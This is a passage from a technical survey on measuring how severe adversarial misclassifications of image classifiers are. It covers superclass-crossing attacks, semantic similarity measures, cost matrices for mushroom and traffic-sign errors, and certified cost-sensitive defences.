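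*H²EDL* (2026), a method for classifying images within a hierarchy, also measures severity only over wrong predictions, so that the result doesn't restate accuracy. It records the depth in the tree at which a prediction first goes wrong, and how many errors still fall under the correct ancestor at a given level. The paper gives a medical reason for measuring severity, which is that counting errors treats confusing two kinds of mole the same as calling a melanoma benign, although the clinical consequences are very different.

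Neither paper concerns attacks. The closest recent work on attacked models is *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, mentioned earlier, which aims attacks at the classes most and least similar to the true one. It measured similarity with either Wu-Palmer or the cosine between text embeddings of the class names from BERT, TinyLLAMA or CLIP. Embeddings give a continuous score, which avoids WordNet's ties. They also remove the need to match labels to WordNet entries by hand, which can introduce errors. Filus and colleagues had to correct "plate" in CIFAR-100 because the default entry was home plate in baseball. But class names alone can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and an embedding of the name alone cannot distinguish them.

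The share of attacks that reached their target, averaged over the 15 combinations of five attacks and three networks, was as follows.

| Source of similarity | Most similar target | Least similar target |
|---|---|---|
| Wu-Palmer | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% |
| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% |

The study concludes that Wu-Palmer and CLIP are best at finding near classes and embeddings are better for distant ones. The averages for distant classes differ by only a few points and vary enormously between attacks, since PGD reached nearly every target and a single FGSM step almost none. Matched comparisons give firmer support, with CLIP's distant target harder to reach than Wu-Palmer's in 11 of the 15 combinations and never easier. CLIP's target was therefore further away for the network, but nobody checked whether people would also call it less similar in meaning.

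The study scored the results with the Dissimilarity Metric (DM), a graded metric related to QI-Vis. DM ranks all classes by how similar their templates are to the true class's template, then scores the new label by its position in that ranking, from 0 for the true class to 1 for the least similar class. Because DM uses ranks, it doesn't need a threshold that suits every network, but the ranking still depends on the model being tested.

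DM averages over all images, so the product rule applies to it too. The lowest average for CLIP's distant targets was 0.012, and the study interprets such low values as a sign that predictions can stay close to the true class under weaker attacks. A simpler explanation is that the attack changed very few labels. With those targets, CW flipped about 1 per cent of images on two of the three networks, and every correctly classified image it failed to flip counts as 0.

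Even for attacks that reached their distant targets almost every time, the average DM was surprisingly low. It never exceeded 0.57, or 0.49 with Wu-Palmer targets, and a class drawn at random would average about 0.5. For these networks, the classes furthest from the true one in WordNet are therefore about as distant as any other class. For the most similar targets, the highest average was 0.23 with both Wu-Palmer and CLIP, well below the random level. Semantic distance is therefore a useful guide to which classes are visually close, but hardly helps identify those that are visually furthest apart.

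## Errors that cross superclasses and attacks that seek them

The scores so far rate the severity of whatever error an attack happens to produce. A cruder measure counts only errors in which the predicted label falls outside the true label's superclass, the broad group of classes that contains it. This measure is useful mainly because an attacker can aim for such errors, which lets researchers test how severe the mistakes could get.

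### Leaving the group

Ma and colleagues call an attacked image a hierarchical adversarial example if it meets four conditions: the model classifies the clean image correctly, the change stays within the permitted budget, the model misclassifies the attacked image, and the wrong label lies outside the true label's superclass. They divide CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, so a change from cat to truck qualifies but a change from cat to dog does not. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) drops the condition about the clean image and calls such images superclass adversarial examples. If every superclass holds a single class, these are ordinary adversarial examples.

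The matching success rate over N images is

SR = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ post-attack label(i) ∉ S(true label(i)) ]

where S(y) is the superclass that contains y. Both papers report one minus this rate, the superclass accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. As with the fooling rate, it matters which images count. Kumano and colleagues include all of them, even the 12.5 per cent that their standard CIFAR-100 model already puts in the wrong superclass before any attack.

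### What an attack does and what it could do

Let s(y, c) be the severity of labelling an image of class y as c, on any scale, with C(x) again the model's label for image x. An attack that produces the perturbation δ_A has an observed severity of

s(y, C(x + δ_A))

while the worst severity anyone could reach within the same budget ε is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of s(y, C(x + δ))

The observed value cannot exceed the maximum but can be far lower, especially under untargeted PGD, whose loss does not depend on which class replaces the true one.

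Results from untargeted attacks are therefore easy to misread. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) attacked adversarially trained models on six datasets with untargeted PGD. On STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, the model almost never labelled a dog as a truck, but an attack aimed at "truck" might have caused this error much more often.

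Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by aiming attacks at severe labels. Measured superclass accuracy, like measured robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on the true value. If two attacks on the same images give different figures, the lower one is closer to the true value.

### Trying every class outside the superclass

Ma and colleagues estimate the worst case by brute force. For each image they list every class outside the true superclass, which makes 95 candidates in CIFAR-100. They take one candidate t as the target and run PGD towards it from a random point within the budget, repeating the step

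x_{j+1} = Π( x_j − α · sign(∇_x ℓ(x_j, t)) )

where ℓ(x, t) is the loss for class t, α is the step size and Π pulls the image back inside the budget. If the model's answer after the last step is t, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next candidate with a fresh random start. The model withstands the attack only if every candidate fails.

The test slightly overstates the model's robustness, because an attempt that aims at "rocket" and ends at "bridge" counts as a failure even when both lie outside the true superclass. It is also slow, since an image needs 95 separate attacks if none succeeds. Ma and colleagues therefore ran it on only 1,000 random test images, but ran the untargeted attack on the whole test set.

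The table gives superclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 200 steps. "Flat" models are single networks with 100 outputs. "Targeted training" is adversarial training in which each attack aims at a random class outside the image's superclass. Ma and colleagues designed the coarse-then-fine models, which are explained below.

| Model | Clean | Untargeted PGD | Worst case |
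|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, standard | 82.57% | 24.94% | 0.0% |
| Flat, adversarial training | 69.81% | 37.02% | 24.0% |
| Flat, targeted training | 75.02% | 40.84% | 21.0% |
| Flat, TRADES | 67.67% | 41.27% | 28.8% |
| Coarse-then-fine, standard | 81.24% | 29.27% | 3.3% |
| Coarse-then-fine, adversarial training | 66.23% | 29.93% | 24.4% |
| Coarse-then-fine, TRADES | 62.49% | 32.36% | 28.9% |

The standard flat model keeps a quarter of images in the right superclass under untargeted PGD, but this is not evidence of robustness, because the worst-case attack moves all 1,000 images out. The flat models with defences keep 12 to 20 percentage points fewer images in the right superclass under the worst-case attack than under untargeted PGD, so they offer some protection against severe errors, but much less than the untargeted figures suggest.

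Relying on the untargeted test can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Targeted training does almost four points better than ordinary adversarial training under untargeted PGD, but three points worse in the worst case. With 1,000 images, each worst-case figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. This reversal is therefore only suggestive, although it also appears with 20, 50 and 100 steps.

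Ma and colleagues trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images with a hierarchical loss, which adds a penalty for putting probability outside the correct superclass, either animals or vehicles. If a model gives four classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two belong to the correct superclass, that superclass has probability 0.6, and the penalty is the cross-entropy of that value. Under untargeted PGD, the new loss raised superclass accuracy from 84.1 to 87.4 per cent, but worst-case superclass accuracy fell from 77.4 to 22.3 per cent. Ma and colleagues do not explain the fall. Training may have flattened the loss that the untargeted attack climbs, leaving the attack with no useful direction, without removing the perturbations themselves. Anyone who chose between the two networks on the untargeted figures would have taken the one that an attacker can make confuse animals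 and vehicles on more than three-quarters of the images.

### A network that decides in two stages

Ma and colleagues' proposed defence splits the decision. A coarse network estimates the probability of each superclass z, and a separate fine network for each superclass estimates the probability of each class y within it. The final answer multiplies the two:

P(y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

For CIFAR-100 this takes one coarse network and twenty fine ones, all trained separately with the same defence. The idea is that the coarse network, with only twenty broad categories to separate, can use its capacity for the boundaries that matter most.

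On CIFAR-100 the gain is negligible. Worst-case superclass accuracy rises from 24.0 to 24.4 per cent with adversarial training, and from 28.8 to 28.9 per cent with TRADES. Those are differences of four images and one image out of 1,000. The paper calls the improvement with adversarial training significant, but it is well within the margin of error. Clean accuracy on the exact class also drops by about ten points, and the 21 small networks together have roughly four times as many parameters as the single ResNet-50 they replace.

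The split also lets an attacker target the coarse network alone. Ma and colleagues tried this with 20 steps, aiming for each of the other superclasses in turn. This attack was weaker than the attack on the whole system for the two models with defences, leaving 30.0 per cent with adversarial training and 29.4 per cent with TRADES. It was stronger for the standard model, cutting the 3.3 per cent in the table to zero. Their general conclusion that attacks through the coarse network are weaker holds only for the models with defences.

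Smaller datasets gave better results. CIFAR-100-5x5 is a subset of CIFAR-100 with 25 classes in five superclasses.

| Worst-case superclass accuracy | Flat | Coarse-then-fine |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 72.00% | 79.52% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.76% | 81.23% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5, adversarial training | 42.20% | 52.32% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5, TRADES | 48.04% | 58.96% |

The ten-point gains with five superclasses are substantial. The 7.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 is harder to attribute to the design, because the flat model there is a ResNet-34 while the coarse-then-fine system consists of ResNet-10s. In the experiment with the hierarchical loss, the baseline, a flat ResNet-10 with ordinary adversarial training, had a worst-case accuracy of 77.4 per cent. Using a smaller network therefore seems to account for more than five of the 7.5 points. Ma and colleagues report results for the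 attack through the coarse network only on CIFAR-100, so nobody knows how much of the gain on the smaller datasets would remain under it.

### Twenty attacks compared

Kumano and colleagues looked for faster ways to find errors that cross superclasses. They compared Ma and colleagues' attack with 19 of their own on CIFAR-100 and on 5,000 ImageNet images, with the ImageNet classes grouped into 558 superclasses. For each dataset, they attacked a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The attacks ran for up to 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and stopped as soon as the predicted label fell outside the original superclass.

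Five of the methods target classes outside the superclass one at a time. The other 15 run once, with a loss that lowers the score of the whole superclass. The table gives superclass accuracy, with the running time on the adversarially trained models in brackets. The figures for ordinary untargeted attacks are the best results from four loss functions.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, adversarially trained | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
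|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary untargeted | 26.5% | 43.1% (2 min) | 12.2% | 26.1% (2 min) |
| Every outside class, in order | 0% | 25.4% (170 min) | 0% | 20.6% (2,030 min) |
| Five most probable outside classes | 0% | 25.7% (7 min) | 0% | 21.9% (9 min) |
| Best single run | 0% | 26.3% (1 min) | 0% | 21.7% (2 min) |

Kumano and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that standard attacks "cannot cause superclass misclassification". On the standard CIFAR-100 model, a standard attack lowers superclass accuracy from 87.5 to 26.5 per cent. On the adversarially trained ImageNet model, attacks aimed at superclass errors raise the rate of such errors by only about five points more than standard attacks do, because the ImageNet superclasses average just 1.79 classes. Many contain only one class, so any misclassification of their images is also a superclass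 error.

Kumano and colleagues' most useful change was to sort the candidates, starting with the outside class that has the highest logit on the clean image, since it is usually the easiest to reach. Ma and colleagues' method appears to take the outside classes in the order of the dataset's index. Trying the full list in sorted order gives the same accuracy and cuts the time from 170 to 138 minutes on CIFAR-100 and from 2,030 to 1,530 on ImageNet. The saving is modest because when no target works, the attack has to try the whole list regardless of order. Most of the speedup comes from stopping after five candidates, which weakens the attack by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet.

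The single-run attacks depend heavily on the loss. The obvious candidate is the sum of the cross-entropies of all classes in the true superclass, and it barely works. It left superclass accuracy at 77.2 per cent on the standard CIFAR-100 model, compared with 87.5 per cent without an attack. Kumano and colleagues explain that the terms conflict, because lowering the probability of one class raises the others. The gradient makes the problem plain. With m classes in the superclass, the derivative of the summed loss with respect to the logit of one of them, class j, is

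m · p_j − 1

If the superclass has five classes and the true class has probability 0.9, this equals 3.5. The attack follows the gradient upwards, so it raises the logit of the correct class. The sum is large whenever any class in the superclass is very improbable, and a confident correct prediction makes the other four improbable.

Another loss sums the logits within each superclass and applies softmax to the totals. Related classes tend to have positive logits, so the correct superclass's probability is almost exactly 1, where the gradient nearly vanishes. That attack left 38.7 per cent on the same model.

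Better losses compare the superclass with its strongest rival outside. One version pushes down only the most probable class in the superclass at each step. It wastes effort, since a sibling can rise as the top class falls, and on the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model it left 28.2 per cent after 100 steps. The best single run in the table weights each logit z_i by its probability and maximises

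− Σ_{i ∈ S} p_i z_i + p_o z_o

where o is the highest-ranked class outside the superclass. This takes every sibling into account but concentrates on the probable ones. For attacks of a single step, the best loss used a smooth maximum of the superclass's logits (the log of the sum of their exponentials), although its lead over the top-class version was never more than one point.

Kumano and colleagues advise against making the full list of targets a standard test, because few laboratories have the computing resources to run it. Their advice is sensible for a yes-or-no count of crossings, since attacks that need less computation find almost as many. It is less sensible for a developer who fears one particular label, because that label may never be among the five most probable.

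### Filters that change the group

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) introduces FilterFool, an attack that disguises its changes as ordinary photo editing. The paper divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 groups based on WordNet, including birds (59 classes), vehicles (68), dogs (130) and devices (172). FilterFool trains a small network to alter each image so that the result resembles the output of a familiar filter, such as detail enhancement or gamma correction, but the classifier assigns it to a class in a different group.

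The part of FilterFool's loss that changes the label sums the positive logits in the original group and subtracts the highest logit outside it. Minimising this part lowers the group's logits together and raises one logit outside the group. The semantic success rate is the share of images whose new label is in a different group from the classifier's label for the clean image.

The table compares this with ordinary success for attacks on ResNet-50, tested on 3,000 images. The last two columns show the results when Shamsabadi and colleagues gave the same attacked images to ResNet-18. Their earlier attack, EdgeFool, sharpens details, and SemanticAdv shifts an image's hue and saturation at random until the label changes.

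| Attack on ResNet-50 | New label | New group | New label, ResNet-18 | New group, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 100.0% | 40.5% | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 37.4% | 35.7% | 16.5% |
| SemanticAdv | 89.0% | 40.6% | 54.0% | 27.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, least-likely class | 100.0% | 96.9% | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| FilterFool (detail enhancement) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 40.7% | 22.1% |

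The two versions of iterated FGSM most clearly show the difference between the severity a tester observes and the severity an attack can reach. Both change the predicted label of every image, but the untargeted version moves it to a different superclass for 40.5 per cent of images, and the version aimed at the least likely class does so for 96.9 per cent. A tester who ran only the untargeted version would conclude that most errors on this network stay within the superclass.

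No norm limits FilterFool's changes, which are larger than those of iterated FGSM, so its perfect score is not a result for a fixed budget. Shamsabadi and colleagues asked 33 people to compare FilterFool images with ordinarily filtered ones, and 83 per cent of the answers were that the two looked the same. This shows that the attack imitates its filter well. But a strong filter can visibly alter a photograph without any attack, and the ordinary detail-enhancement filter alone changed ResNet-50's label on 29 per cent of images.

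Much of the advantage disappears on a model the attacker did not use. Of the FilterFool images that changed ResNet-18's label, 54 per cent changed the group, compared with 46 per cent for EdgeFool, which does not aim at other groups. A wrong label drawn at random would change the group about 90 per cent of the time. SemanticAdv's crude colour shifts crossed groups on ResNet-18 more often than FilterFool did, but with bigger and less natural changes. Aiming at another group did help with ordinary transfer, as other classifiers changed their label 8 per cent more often than with a version of FilterFool that accepts any new label. This is probably because an image pushed away from its whole group often still gets the label of another class in that group.

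The top-K version of the semantic success rate counts an attack as successful only if none of the model's K highest-ranked classes belongs to the original group. It detects attacks that put a class from another group on top but leave the rest of the list unchanged. As K goes from 1 to 5 to 10, the rate for the least-likely-class attack falls from 95 to 75 to 58 per cent, while the rate for FilterFool with linear detail enhancement falls from 100 to 97 to 95. The attacks differ because FilterFool's loss pushes down every class in the original group, while the least-likely-class attack's loss only raises its target. A photo-search service that shows ten guesses would therefore still return something relevant for many images altered by the least-likely-class attack, but for almost none altered by FilterFool.

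### Where the line falls

All these figures depend on how classes are grouped into superclasses, and Ma and colleagues' results for standard flat models show how strongly. The three networks classify almost no images correctly under untargeted PGD, so nearly every image that stays in its superclass has been misclassified as a sibling class. The chance column gives the share of random wrong labels that would fall within the correct superclass.

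| Dataset | Superclasses | Stay inside by chance | Stay inside under untargeted PGD | Stay inside in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 47% | 79.7% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5 | 5 | 17% | 65.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 4% | 24.9% | 0% |

The paper rounds the chance levels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to 50 and 5 per cent, which would be right if the true class were also a possible outcome. In CIFAR-100, four of the 99 wrong labels share the true class's superclass, or 4.0 per cent. In CIFAR-10, five of the nine wrong labels do so for an animal and three for a vehicle, so the weighted average is 46.7 per cent.

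Errors stay within a group about six times as often as expected by chance on CIFAR-100, but only 1.7 times as often on CIFAR-10, where they look mildest. If scores weren't compared with chance, a developer could improve a model's score simply by merging groups. For undefended networks, the worst case is the same under all three groupings, which is another reason to prefer it as a measure.

Some of CIFAR-100's official groupings are also odd. "Vehicles 1" includes the bus, the bicycle and the train, while the streetcar is in "vehicles 2" with the rocket and the lawn-mower. Misclassifying a bus as a streetcar therefore counts as a severe error, but misclassifying it as a bicycle does not. Confusing a wolf with a fox also crosses superclasses, because the wolf is a large carnivore and the fox a medium-sized mammal. In FilterFool's grouping, Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the semantic success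 of ordinary attacks largely to confusion between devices and containers, and many of those errors may be harmless. Six ordinary attacks led to a prediction of another breed on 317 to 352 of 390 dog images, so the 40 per cent average is a poor guide to results on either dogs or devices and containers.

A team can define superclasses to suit its purpose. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention dividing 365 kinds of scene into 60 private and 305 non-private ones, where the person altering the photograph wants to stop software from recognising a private setting. Kumano and colleagues propose grouping classes by danger as future work. Even with such groupings, two classes in the same superclass can require very different actions.

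Every crossing also counts the same, which limits what "worst case" means here. Ma and colleagues' attack stops at the first outside class it reaches. Because it sorts classes by logit, it finds the nearest one, which is likely to be among the mildest errors that still count. An attack that turns a bus into a streetcar counts as a full success and never tries "cloud". To find the worst severity on a graded scale, a tester would have to sort the candidates from most to least severe and record the first one that succeeds. This would take about as much computation as the full search, but it would identify the most severe label the attack can reach, not just whether a crossing is possible.

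### Attacks and defences since 2025

In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) provide a rough measure of how much harder it is to change an image's broad category than its class within that category. Their system, which covers 393 ImageNet classes, first sorts an image into one of eight broad categories, such as bird, vehicle or clothes, and then passes it to a separate network for that category. They ran DeepFool and PGD against both the coarse network and the fine one. The table gives the average L2 norm of the change as a share of the image's L2 norm.

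| Attack | Change only the fine label | Change the broad category | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0020 | 0.0045 | 2.3 |
| PGD | 0.0078 | 0.0262 | 3.4 |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so its ratio is the better guide to distance. The nearest boundary between broad categories is a little over twice as far from the image as the nearest boundary within one, but that distance is still less than half a per cent of the image's norm. Both attacks changed the broad category of all 1,000 test images, on a coarse network that is 96 per cent accurate without an attack. Two-stage classification gives no protection by itself, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' result for their standard model.

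Heidarizadeh and colleagues also designed an attack that changes the classifier's heatmap, an estimate of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. The attack lowers the pixels' contributions to the original class and raises their contributions to the runner-up. In one example, the classifier labels a car as "clothes" after the attack shifts the heatmap's emphasis from the car to the person inside. The error crosses a superclass, but the new label still describes something in the picture, since the person is presumably wearing clothes.

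*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that defending exact classes does not protect broader ones. It tested CLIP models that earlier methods had trained to resist attacks on labels such as "horse" and "taxi". Attacks on the models' choice between superclasses one level up, such as "equine" and "car", left them with poor robust accuracy. The same perturbations also caused many errors on exact classes. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written labels, so part of the weakness may come from training that never used the broader words, a problem that a classifier with fixed outputs does not have.

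The paper's remedy is to attack all levels at once during training. For a photograph of a wolf, the method creates a text label for each level, from wolf through canine and mammal to animal. It then searches for a perturbation that raises a weighted sum of the losses at every level, with the most weight on the exact class and less on each level above it. No photograph shows "mammal" in general, so the method represents it with the average of several images from the group. It places these averages in a hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that fits tree structures with little distortion.

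With a limit of 1/255, accuracy under PGD averaged 44.3 per cent over 15 datasets with one class tree and 45.4 per cent with five, compared with 43.9 per cent for the best earlier method. At 4/255, the single-tree version scored 9.9 per cent against 9.5. These scores are for exact classes, so they show that training on the hierarchy does not reduce ordinary robustness, but they do not measure how often an attacker who tried could still make the classifier label a horse as a taxi.

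## Severity as the cost of a particular mistake

Semantic and superclass scores rate a mistake by how different the old and new labels are. This difference is fairly easy to measure, but it often predicts harm poorly. People who rely on a classifier mostly care about the consequences of its mistakes, such as whether someone eats a poisonous mushroom or a car speeds up when it shouldn't.

### Where meaning and harm part

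Confusing close relatives can be dangerous, as with ImageNet's edible and poisonous fungi. *FungiTastic* (2024), a dataset of fungus photographs, includes a scoring rule that gives a penalty of 100 for labelling a poisonous species as edible, 1 for labelling an edible species as poisonous, and 0 for any confusion within either group.

The severity of misclassifying a road sign also depends on which wrong label the classifier gives. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) simulated the effect of an infrared LED display on traffic-sign classifiers, which misclassified a German 30 km/h sign as a 50, 70 or 80 km/h sign. A car that followed the wrong limit could drive at more than twice the legal speed.

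Confusing two labels with unrelated meanings can be harmless. One attack made GoogLeNet label a mixing bowl as "wool", which is far from the correct meaning, but in a photo album the error would only misfile one picture.

Harm also depends on the direction of the mistake, which a distance cannot express. The Wu-Palmer similarity of two species is the same whichever one is in the photograph, but under FungiTastic's rule the penalty for confusing them in one direction is 100 times the penalty in the other.

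The same mistake can also do more harm in one place than another. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) found that two black or white stickers, placed at the same position on different signs, most often made a classifier label the signs as pedestrian crossings. A car that stopped for a non-existent crossing might lose only a few seconds on a quiet street, but could cause a crash if it was merging onto a motorway.

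### The cost matrix

A cost matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The entry cost(j, k) is the harm of labelling an image of class j as k. Correct answers cost 0. The expected cost of an attack is the average over the N attacked images:

expected cost = (1/N) Σ_i cost(y_i, C(x_i + δ_i))

where y_i is the true class and C(x) is again the model's label for x. A model also makes costly errors on clean images, so the harm that the attack adds is this figure minus the same average without the attack.

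Two earlier measures are special cases of expected cost. If every wrong label costs 1 and the rows stand for pre-attack labels, the expected cost is the fooling rate. If labels outside the true superclass cost 1 and labels inside it cost 0, the expected cost is the superclass success rate. Using the fooling rate therefore still involves a judgement about harm, because it assigns every wrong label the same cost.

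Suppose a model correctly labels 100 photographs each of chanterelles (edible), porcini (edible) and death caps (poisonous). The table shows how many of these images each of two attacks makes the model mislabel, and the costs FungiTastic assigns to those mistakes.

| Mistake | Cost | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle read as porcini | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Porcini read as chanterelle | 0 | 60 | 20 |
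| Chanterelle read as death cap | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Porcini read as death cap | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Death cap read as chanterelle | 100 | 0 | 5 |

Attack A flips 180 of the 300 images, a fooling rate of 60 per cent, and attack B flips 45, or 15 per cent. A also has the higher superclass success rate: it moves 20 per cent of images between edible and poisonous, while B moves 1.7 per cent. But B's expected cost is 500/300 = 1.67, more than eight times A's, which is 60/300 = 0.20.

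All of B's cost comes from five photographs, so the estimate is imprecise. With 100 death caps in the test, its 95 per cent margin of error is about ±1.4. Measuring rare, high-cost mistakes precisely requires a large test set or one with extra images of the dangerous classes.

### Who sets the costs, and how much they matter

Multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change how the attacks rank, so only the ratios between costs matter. If calling a death cap edible costs r times as much as a false alarm, A's total cost is 60 and B's is 5r, so B is worse when r is above 12. A ratio of 100 makes B the worse attack, but a ratio of 10, which other researchers have used for traffic signs and skin lesions, makes A worse.

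Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, scored the severity of every possible confusion between traffic signs. They used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one. A harmless confusion scores 0, a minor one 1, and one that could lead to a serious accident 10.

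Under a PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.03, a VGG16 model trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, classified 56.8 per cent of the attacked images correctly, and an EfficientNetB0 model classified 55.5 per cent correctly. VGG16 looks slightly more robust by accuracy, but it made 195 severe errors, compared with 118 for EfficientNetB0. The average cost per image works out at 0.55 for VGG16 and 0.42 for EfficientNetB0.

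They also combined these two models with AlexNet in several voting systems. Under the same kind of attack, a majority vote was right on 61.7 per cent of images and made 338 severe errors, while a weighted average of the models' probabilities was right on 62.2 per cent and made 48. Much of the difference in severe errors is probably because the majority system used AlexNet's answer when all three models disagreed, and AlexNet made 539 severe errors when tested alone.

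EfficientNetB0 made fewer minor errors and fewer severe errors than VGG16, so its total severity score would be lower whatever positive scores replaced 1 and 10, provided that harmless errors deserve a 0. Some of the errors rated harmless are debatable. The matrix gives a 0 to reading a stop sign as "danger" or "go right", and to reading "go right" as a speed limit of 120. A car that misses a stop sign at a junction may well hit something. EfficientNetB0 made about 184 more errors rated harmless than VGG16 did. The order would reverse if, among the errors rated harmless, EfficientNetB0 had 80 more than VGG16 that deserved a 10.

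The result reverses on ArTS, a second dataset of traffic signs. Under the same attack, EfficientNetB0 was more accurate than VGG16 (92.1 against 90.2 per cent) but made 40 severe errors to VGG16's 26. It scores worse than VGG16 whenever a severe error counts more than about 1.3 times as much as a minor one. Neither model is safer in general, even under a single scoring rule.

The people most exposed to the harm, such as pedestrians, rarely get to choose how heavily each mistake counts. Publishing the full table of which classes the attack turned into which would let anyone apply their own weights.

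### The adversary chooses the mistake

A more serious weakness is that expected cost, like any observed severity, can be far below the worst that an attacker could do within the same budget. In the mushroom example, attack B made the model call five death caps edible. If an attacker who targeted the edible labels could make the model call 80 death caps edible, the expected cost would be at least 8,000/300 = 26.7, sixteen times B's figure.

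The remedy is to report the worst-case cost as well. This is the maximum severity from the previous section, measured in costs and averaged over images. It depends on the model, the images and the budget ε, but not on the attack, so it can be used to rank models and defences but not attacks. Expected cost can be used to rank all three. An attack that targets the highest-cost labels first gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost.

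Worst-case cost may overstate the risk from an attacker who isn't trying to maximize that cost. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) gives the example of malware detection. Flagging a harmless program inconveniences its user, but the attacker may gain only from getting a malicious program through. The defender's costs and the attacker's rewards can therefore require separate matrices.

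Worst-case cost also can't distinguish between models when an attacker can produce any label on any image, because all such models get the maximum score. Many undefended networks are nearly this vulnerable. In that case, it is more useful to measure how large a perturbation must be to produce a high-cost label, or to train a model that prevents attackers from producing those labels.

### Proving that a costly label is out of reach

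Zhang and Evans took the second approach. They built on earlier work that certifies robustness, which means proving that no perturbation within the budget can change a model's answer. For an image of class j and a wrong label k, their method computes a lower bound J_k on j's score minus k's across all permitted perturbations. If J_k is positive, no attack within the budget can make the model output k. The exact set of possible outputs is too complex to search, so the method searches a larger, simpler set that contains it. The method can therefore fail to rule out a label that no attack within the budget could reach.

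The costs enter through the training loss, which for one image of class j is essentially

cross-entropy on the clean image + α · log(1 + Σ_k cost(j, k) · exp(−J_k))

Labels with a cost of 0 add nothing to the sum, and a larger cost puts more weight on raising J_k. The parameter α sets the weight of robustness relative to clean accuracy. Raising α lowered the error on costly mistakes but increased ordinary classification error.

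Zhang and Evans report the cost-sensitive robust error when every cost is 0 or 1. This is the share of images in the relevant classes for which the method failed to rule out at least one costly label. The table compares training for overall robustness with training on selected mistakes, for L∞ limits of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Costly mistake | Overall robust training | Cost-sensitive training |
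|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: odd digit read as any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog read as any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: animal read as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

The largest relative gains came when only one pair of classes mattered. Clean accuracy barely fell on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10. The effect on overall robustness is less clear, because Zhang and Evans report an overall robust error of 13.8 per cent for the MNIST baseline but do not tabulate the matching figure for their own models. They argue that training for overall robustness uses much of a network's capacity on unimportant mistakes, so their gains may come partly from weaker protection against those mistakes. The method therefore depends on the mistakes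 marked zero in the matrix being unimportant in practice.

When mistakes have graded costs, severity can be measured by the "robust cost", which adds up the costs of all the labels that the certification method cannot rule out for each image, then averages the totals over images. In one test, the attacker is a cheque forger who profits from turning a digit into a larger one, and the cost is the square of the difference between the two digits. Cost-sensitive training lowered the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947.

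In a variant where the opposite mistakes cost 0.1, the researchers also tested ordinary cost-sensitive training, which ignores attacks. It cut the average cost of mistakes on clean images from 0.054 to 0.016, but the robust cost stayed at 85.197, the same as for a normally trained network. That is the highest value this cost matrix allows on MNIST's test images, so the method could not rule out any wrong label for any image. An attacker might not be able to produce them all, because the bound is loose for networks not trained with it.

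Robust cost also differs from worst-case cost because it sums the costs of all the wrong labels that are still possible, whereas an attacker can produce only one. For a zero with all nine wrong labels still possible, the forger's costs add up to 285, but the highest single cost is 81. Using the maximum instead of the sum would give an upper bound on worst-case cost. The gap between that and the lower bound from targeted attacks would show how much is still uncertain.

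### Certificates for larger networks

Zhang and Evans could certify only small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, use a method that works on larger ones. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the correct label has probability p_A under noise of strength σ, and its strongest rival has probability p_B, no change with an L2 size below

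(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To make this certified radius cost-sensitive, Xin and colleagues let p_B be the probability of the strongest costly rival and ignore the harmless ones.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the correct label has probability 0.60, a harmless wrong label 0.35, and a harmful one 0.05. The ordinary radius is 0.16 and the cost-sensitive radius is 0.47. An attack whose size is between the two radii might change the prediction to the harmless label, but it cannot change it to the harmful one. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

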